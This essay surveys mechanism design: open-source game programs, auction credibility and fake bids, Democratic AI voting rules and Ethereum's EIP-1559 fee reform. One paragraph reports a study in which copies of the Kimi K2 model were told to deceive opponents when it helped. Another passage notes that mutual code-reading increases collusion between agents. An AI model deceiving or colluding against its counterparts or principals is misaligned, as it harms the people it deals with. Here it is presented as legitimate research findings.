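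The simplest example for the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, even though the game is played only once. The same idea extends to other games. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs that read each other's code can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure by itself.

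Requiring identical code is fragile, because one extra space makes two programs different. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a more robust program called DupocBot. It cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each is waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it never cooperates without a proof. Duclaux and colleagues also found that letting programs learn more about each other increases cooperation, including collusion.

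Reading arbitrary code turned out to be much harder than the theory suggests. In an open tournament in 2013, programs received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random (Glass, 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*).

Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. But the question doesn't distinguish tit for tat from a program that always cooperates, a difference that would matter to an opponent looking for someone to exploit.

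The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other, and let them rewrite the programs after each of ten matches. They told some copies to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. Other agents exploited the second group only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs made most use of their opponents' code in the first match. After that, they relied more on the history of play, while the model studied the opponent's previous program between matches. Access to an opponent's code may therefore be most useful when agents have not played each other before.

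### The risk of being readable

A readable agent can reveal too much. In the earlier example, the seller has a limit of $60 and the buyer has a limit of $100. If the buyer's code shows that it accepts any price up to its limit, a seller who reads it will ask for $100 and take the whole surplus. The buyer could instead publish a program that refuses anything above $65, which makes accepting $65 the seller's best reply. But the seller can do the same with a minimum of $95, and if both publish such programs, they lose a deal worth $40.

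Glass tested what happens when agents publish their strategies in ordinary prose. In each round, one player could split 60 points with another or keep them all, and its strategy could depend on the other player's published strategy. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and made the choice. Of the nine strategies, the winner shared only with those that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came eighth, because four of the nine kept all the points when paired with it. The one that always kept all the points came last. Two other models each made the same choice as Claude in at least 78 of the 81 decisions.

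Glass's scoring favored cooperation, since points were worth less the more a player had. A player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. The judge also helped when two copies of the winning strategy met, because the text was consistent with both players sharing or both taking, and the judge chose sharing. Above all, each player's document controlled its decision, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another. Outside the experiment, an agent would need a commitment device to make its document equally reliable.

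An agent might reduce the risk by disclosing only what its partner needs. The buyer could prove that it has enough money and will pay on delivery without revealing its highest price. An evaluator can test this by pairing the agent with two versions of the same opponent, one that sees the disclosure and one that doesn't, and comparing both sides' profits. If the combined profit rises but the agent's own profit falls, the disclosure helped cooperation at the principal's expense.

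### Simplicity and performance

For a single item, there is little conflict between simplicity and performance. As *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) explains, an ascending auction is obviously strategy-proof and gives the item to whoever values it most. Other problems are harder. Top trading cycles, for example, is a strategy-proof method for swapping goods such as houses. Participants in effect point to the house they want most and trade around any loop that forms. Li proves that it has no obviously strategy-proof version for three or more participants.

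A designer can still make such a method easier. Zhang reports an experiment by Bó and Hakimov in which participants picked one object at a time instead of submitting a ranked list. In one version of top trading cycles, truthful play rose from 35% to 55%, although the new procedure was not obviously strategy-proof. Breaking a decision into steps does not always help. In an experiment on rationing by Brown, Stephenson and Velez, an obviously strategy-proof procedure led to the intended outcome no more often than asking people directly what they wanted. The researchers attributed this to mistakes that accumulated over the many steps.

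An evaluator should therefore compare rules by what the parties achieve with them, mistakes included. A complicated rule that would produce gains of 100 with perfect play but produces 88 in practice is worse than a simple one that produces 94. The better rule can depend on the participants, since people might do better under the simple rule and strong agents under the complicated one. CoopEval suggests that agents also cooperate more under rules they find easy to understand, but this needs a direct test. An open clock auction has the drawback of helping a cartel enforce its agreement, because members can see when one of them stays in longer than agreed.

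### Explaining a rule and explaining an outcome

A party needs the rule explained before it decides whether to join, and the outcome explained afterwards, especially if it lost. *Explainability in Mechanism Design*, by Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, points out that a system serving one user can explain how its choice serves that user's goal. A mechanism that combines conflicting preferences may have to explain to someone why the result was bad for them.

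In one example, three housemates share three rooms at a total rent of $3. Each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. One solution gives everyone their favorite room but charges the first housemate the whole $3. Nobody envies anybody, because the first housemate gains nothing after paying rent and would also gain nothing from a free room they don't want. The absence of envy is a recognized standard of fairness and justifies the outcome, but this justification probably won't satisfy the person paying. If each paid $1, all three would gain $2, still without envy. An explanation that compares an outcome with its alternatives can therefore reveal a weakness that a correct justification leaves out.

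In a strategy-proof auction, the outcome can be fairly easy to explain to a losing bidder. If they bid $50 for an item that sold for $60, the operator can tell them that they could have won only by paying more than the item was worth to them. This reveals something about a rival's bid, so the operator has to weigh the explanation against that rival's privacy. The explanation also doesn't show that the $60 bid was real, which depends on whether the operator follows the rules.

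User satisfaction, which Suryanarayana and colleagues want explanations to increase, is a poor test of an explanation when interests conflict, because a persuasive falsehood could score just as well. An evaluator could instead show participants an explanation, give them new cases, and ask what they would receive and whether a different report would have earned them more. The evaluator could also include a few rules that aren't strategy-proof, with equally reassuring descriptions, to test whether participants can tell when honesty would cost them money.

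## Getting rules accepted by parties with opposed interests

People who understand a rule may still reject it. Their acceptance depends on whether they gain by taking part, trust the operator to follow the rules, and think the rules were chosen fairly. A trader may profit from an auction but suspect the auctioneer of inventing bids, or trust the auctioneer but resent having had no say in the fees.

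### Side payments

Suppose a reform raises the total gain of two parties from 100 to 120, but lowers A's gain from 60 to 50 and raises B's from 40 to 70. A will agree only if B pays it at least 10, and B will pay at most 30. A payment of 20 leaves A with 70 and B with 50, so both are 10 better off. Economists call this a side payment. In principle, for any reform that raises the total, some side payment leaves both parties better off.

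The parties may not find a payment they both accept if neither knows the other's figures. B might claim to gain only 15 from the reform, and A might claim to lose 25. No payment would satisfy both claims, so they would miss a gain of 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite identified this difficulty for buyers and sellers who hide their price limits. If B is a million users who each gain a little, each would also rather let the others pay.

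The payment also depends on what happens if A refuses. If A can block the reform, B has to pay at least 10. But if B can impose the reform, and A could get only 45 by leaving, A will stay for 50 without any payment. The new rules then satisfy voluntary participation, even though A has lost 10. An evaluator should therefore compare each party's result both with what it had under the old rules and with what it could get elsewhere.

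### How an auctioneer can cheat unnoticed

These calculations assume that the operator follows the rules. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies when an auctioneer has a reason to do so. In its model, the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately. A "safe deviation" is a way of breaking the rules that leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation for what they saw. The false $99 bid in the second-price auction described earlier is safe because the winner, who bid $100, can't rule out that it was real. An auction is credible if no safe deviation would earn the auctioneer more on average than following the rules.

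Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted to charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. They also cite a trade newsletter's report that some online advertising auctions raised their minimum prices after the bids came in.

Akbarpour and Li prove that a revenue-maximizing auction can have any two of the properties below but not all three. They assume that only the winner pays and that bidders' private values are independent and come from the same distribution.

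| Auction | One sealed bid each | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what they bid and would notice any other price. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer can invent bids but doesn't know how high the real bidders will go. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the second-to-last bidder has just quit at $60. The auctioneer can sell at $60 now or use a fake bid to push the price to $70. The remaining bidder's value is between $60 and $100, so there is a 25% chance they quit and the item goes unsold. The fake bid would bring in $52.50 on average, which is less than the $60 from selling now.

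The ascending auction is also obviously strategy-proof, but it can take many rounds, and some advertising auctions have to finish in milliseconds. First-price auctions are fast, but Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that even the revenue-maximizing one isn't credible if only the seller knows what the item cost her, because she can profit by manipulating the minimum price. An ascending auction can still be credible in this case.

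### Cryptographic commitments

Cryptography can make a fast, strategy-proof auction much harder to rig. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) describes an auction in which each bidder first sends the auctioneer a commitment, which hides the bid from the auctioneer and prevents the bidder from changing it. The auctioneer forwards all the commitments to all the bidders, who then reveal their bids to everyone.

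The auctioneer can still add its own boxes and decide later which ones to open. Suppose the real bids are $5 and $10, and the auctioneer has added fake bids of $7, $9 and $11. After seeing the real bids, it opens the $7 and $9 boxes and leaves the $11 box shut. The winner then pays $9 instead of $5.

Ferreira and Weinberg solve this by fining anyone who leaves a box shut and giving the money to the winner. With a $5 fine, hiding the $11 bid would cost the auctioneer more than the $4 it gained. The auctioneer could have added only the $7 and $9 bids, but it would have needed to guess the real bids in advance. If the highest real bid had been $8, the auctioneer would have had to either pay a fine for hiding the $9 bid or open it and fail to sell the item.

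A large enough fine provably removes the auctioneer's incentive to cheat if very high bidder values are sufficiently rare. For some distributions with more extreme values, no fine is large enough, even with a single bidder. The result doesn't contradict Akbarpour and Li's theorem, because this auction takes two rounds and assumes the auctioneer can't break the cryptography.

In *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for markets where personal AI agents buy computing services that share limited capacity. In their simulations, fake bids raised the operator's revenue by 0.9 to 2.2% of total welfare. The bids moved money from users to the operator without reducing total welfare, so a test that scored only welfare would have missed the cheating.

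Lovén and colleagues suggest making bids public, using commitments, or keeping the operator's income independent of the payments. The last option fails if the operator owns even a small stake in a business that receives the payments. None of the three stops a supplier that earns a share of the payments from driving up prices by understating its capacity.

### Voting on a learned rule

When any of several rules would leave everyone better off than no rule, the parties still have to choose one. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained an AI system to design a rule that people would vote for (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022).

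The game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, which is at most 10. Players choose how many coins to put into a common fund and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so the game is a social dilemma.

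The researchers compared the learned rule with three others. Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and the other players each contribute both of their 2 coins. The 11 coins grow to 17.6. The table shows how each rule would divide that total, and the share of votes the learned rule won against each alternative across all the experiment's groups.

| Rival rule | Divides the fund by | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets | Votes for the learned rule |
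|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

To design the learned rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how thousands of earlier players had contributed. They had these simulated players vote mainly for the rule that paid them more relative to the coins they started with. They then used reinforcement learning to train another network to divide the fund in the way that won the most simulated votes. The resulting rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it gave almost nothing back to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

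New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted between the two. Each rule's share of the group's votes set the chance that a final paid game would use it, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. The learned rule also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they received.

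The learned rule's narrowest win, with 54.5% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, depended on how unequal the players were. According to Koster and colleagues' preprint, it won 64.5% when everyone had 10 coins, but only 43.5% when the poorer players had 2. The published paper combines the two most unequal settings, where the learned rule won 47.4%, and reports no reliable difference. The 54.5% is therefore an average over the inequality levels the researchers chose to test.

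The votes are also weak evidence that people thought the rule was fair. After voting, players answered seven questions about the two rules. The best predictor of their vote, by a wide margin, was which rule they expected to make them better off. Voters can misjudge which rule benefits them, much as people with weaker agents in Project Deal seemed not to notice their worse results.

### When a majority votes against a minority

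Suppose a rule gives three players 1 extra coin each and takes 4 from the fourth. It passes by three votes to one, although the group's total falls by 1. The fourth player could pay each of the others slightly more than 1 coin to vote against it, but would lose more than 3 coins to keep things as they were.

Koster and colleagues trained another rule on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When the players had unequal amounts, this rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer ones, who formed the majority. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost. The original learned rule beat this one with 57.2% of the votes.

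This is reassuring only for minorities that have something to withhold. When the poorer players had 2 coins each, the one rich player held 10 of the group's 16 coins. If three players had 10 coins each and one had 2, the majority could give the poor player nothing and risk losing only 2 of the 32 coins. None of the elections used a group like this, so they can't show whether the approach would protect a poor minority.

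Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest building protections for minorities into the system's objective. Requiring unanimous agreement would also protect minorities, but it would let one party hold out for a better deal. In the two-party example, A could demand nearly all of B's gain of 30.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by many of the same researchers, calls this problem "group alignment". When people disagree, designers have to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. The review suggests choosing stakeholders more carefully, using better voting rules, or selecting representatives at random. It also warns that training a system on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and political leadership. Koster and colleagues' players, for example, voted during a session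 of 20 to 30 minutes with no discussion.

Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept the tax policy of the AI Economist, a system that learned to set taxes in a simulated economy. In the original study, its tax rates exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for people with lower incomes. The simulated workers had no vote on the policy, which did well by the measure its designers chose, a combination of productivity and equality.

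People may also behave differently if they know their choices will train the rule. A rich player might refuse to contribute during training, for example, to teach the system that rich players need generous treatment. Tacchetti and colleagues say that neither the training process nor the finished rule is guaranteed to withstand this kind of strategy.

They add that policies gain legitimacy by being transparent, which is difficult for rules that a neural network has learned. Koster and colleagues gave their system no memory, so its rule depends only on the current round and can be described in words. Players rated it more transparent and predictable than equal shares, which is hard to believe, since equal shares is about the simplest rule possible. The players may have given higher ratings to the rule they preferred.

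### Ethereum's fee reform

In August 2021, Ethereum changed how users pay for transactions, despite opposition from most of the miners who produced its blocks. Before then, users bid in a first-price auction and the miner kept the whole payment. The reform, EIP-1559, requires every transaction in a block to pay a base fee. The software calculates this fee from the previous block, raising it by 12.5% if that block was completely full and lowering it by 12.5% if it was empty. Users state the most they will pay and can add a tip. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (Roughgarden, 2020) gives an example in which the base fee is 100 and a user offers a tip of 4 and a maximum of 200. The user pays 104. The miner gets 4 and the network destroys the other 100.

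Users stood to gain a simpler way to bid, since they could usually set their maximum bid at what the transaction was worth to them. Owners of ether, Ethereum's currency, also stood to gain, because destroying some of it makes the rest scarcer. Miners stood to lose the base fee. They had earned a record $1.3 billion in February 2021, about half of it from fees, according to *Ethereum's 'EIP 1559' Fee Market Overhaul Greenlit for July*.

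Roughgarden, a computer scientist who declared no financial interest in Ethereum, concluded that the reform would make bidding easier and fees less variable. He also concluded that no fee mechanism was likely to lower average fees by much while demand exceeded the network's capacity. Ethereum couldn't just use a second-price auction, he explained, because a miner could add fake transactions to raise the price. A base fee that depends only on earlier blocks prevents this.

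The base fee can't go to the miner of the same block either. If the fee is 100 and a user will pay only 60, the miner could include the transaction, collect 100 and secretly refund 40, which would in effect bring back the first-price auction. If the network destroys the 100, the miner can't afford the refund.

But the fee can be kept from that miner without destroying it. Roughgarden also considers paying it to the miners of later blocks. In principle, that could have given users the simpler bidding and left miners as a group with most of their income, though ether's owners would not have gained. The miners' objection is strongest here, because the simpler bidding didn't require them to lose the base fee.

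*Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) points out that Roughgarden's guarantees about miners' behavior within a single block assume the miners are short-sighted. A miner who expects to produce many blocks might leave one partly empty to lower the next base fee. Roughgarden considered such long-term strategies and thought the obstacles to them were as strong as under the old auction.

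### The miners' opposition

SparkPool, one of the largest groups of miners, called the reform a tyranny of the majority and "robbery", according to the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher. Another large group, Ethermine, asked developers to find a solution that didn't destroy fees, so that miners could support it (quoted in AMBCrypto). F2Pool (2021) supported the reform but complained that nobody had properly analyzed its effect on miners' income and that developers should have consulted miners earlier.

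Some users also found the proposal hard to judge. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) describes a community survey in which respondents complained that there was no formal specification or proof that people could check. Roughgarden's analysis partly met this need, but it did not settle who should get the money.

When developers scheduled the reform, groups with more than 60% of Ethereum's mining power opposed it. Some miners planned to protest on April 1 by moving 51% of the network's mining power to the Ethermine pool for 51 hours, but Ethermine's share never rose above 20% that day. Chandler suggests in *‘Educational Show of Force’ Fails as New EIP Quells Ethereum Miner Discontent* that a counterproposal had calmed the miners.

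They also had few good alternatives. They could have kept the old version of Ethereum running as a separate currency, but this would have paid little unless users had followed them. ChainCatcher notes that Ethereum Classic, which had split from Ethereum years earlier, was used far less. Deribit Insights argued that supporting the reform was the miners' best strategy. Like A without a veto, they could expect to earn less than before but more than if they left. Their decision to keep mining shows that they had no better option, but it doesn't show that they thought the reform was fair.

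### What changed after the reform

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, compared about two weeks of data from before the reform with two weeks from later that August. As Roughgarden predicted, overall fee levels changed little at first. Transaction waiting times fell, and fees within the same block became more similar. Competing blocks, which can make the network less secure, became about 3% more common.

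People who used the new bidding method paid a median fee of 45 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of computation, while those who kept the old one paid 54. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the new method made it easier to choose a bid. But people chose which method to use, and those who switched may have paid less because they had better software or were in less of a hurry.

MEV, the profit from choosing and ordering transactions, became a much larger share of miners' income, mainly because they no longer received the base fee. Flashbots had expected MEV to make up for only part of their losses. Liu and colleagues warn that this larger share might encourage miners to invest more in extracting MEV, so users may have paid for some of what miners lost. They didn't estimate the monetary value of the shorter waits, so their results can't show whether users gained enough to have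 compensated the miners.

### Credible neutrality

Supporters of a disputed rule often say that it doesn't favor anyone in particular. Vitalik Buterin, who founded Ethereum and proposed EIP-1559, made this a standard for designers in *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (2020). He observes that people object when developers give new coins to recipients they have picked, but often don't mind when a blockchain pays billions of dollars to miners. According to the summary on Inevitable Ethereum's reference page *credible neutrality*, he defines a mechanism as credibly neutral if it doesn't discriminate for or against specific people, it treats everyone as fairly as possible, and people can see that it does.

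An evaluator can test part of this by swapping the participants' names and checking that their results swap too. EIP-1559 passes because the base fee is the same for everyone. But all the redistribution rules in the voting experiment also pass, including the learned one, which Koster and colleagues built to ignore which player was which. In the example with 17.6 coins, these rules gave the rich player between 2.5 and 8.0 coins. Evaluators can use the test to catch favoritism, but not to help people choose among rules that treat rich and poor so differently.

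SparkPool's complaint about EIP-1559 illustrates the same limitation. The reform treated all miners alike, but it moved money from miners to people who owned ether. An evaluator could separate judgments of fairness from self-interest by asking people to vote on a rule before and after assigning them roles. If most people support the rule at first and those who become miners then oppose it, their own losses probably explain the change. If many people reject it before they know their roles, the designer should take the complaint more seriously.

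A neutral rule can also produce biased results if the people who carry it out are not neutral. Blockworks' *credible neutrality*, an undated collection of news items, mentions a month in which "MEV censorship" on Ethereum was roughly 70%. This censorship occurs when block producers leave out certain valid transactions. Reading the protocol's code wouldn't reveal it, because the rules let block producers choose which transactions to include. An evaluator would have to submit similar transactions from different addresses and compare how long each one waits.
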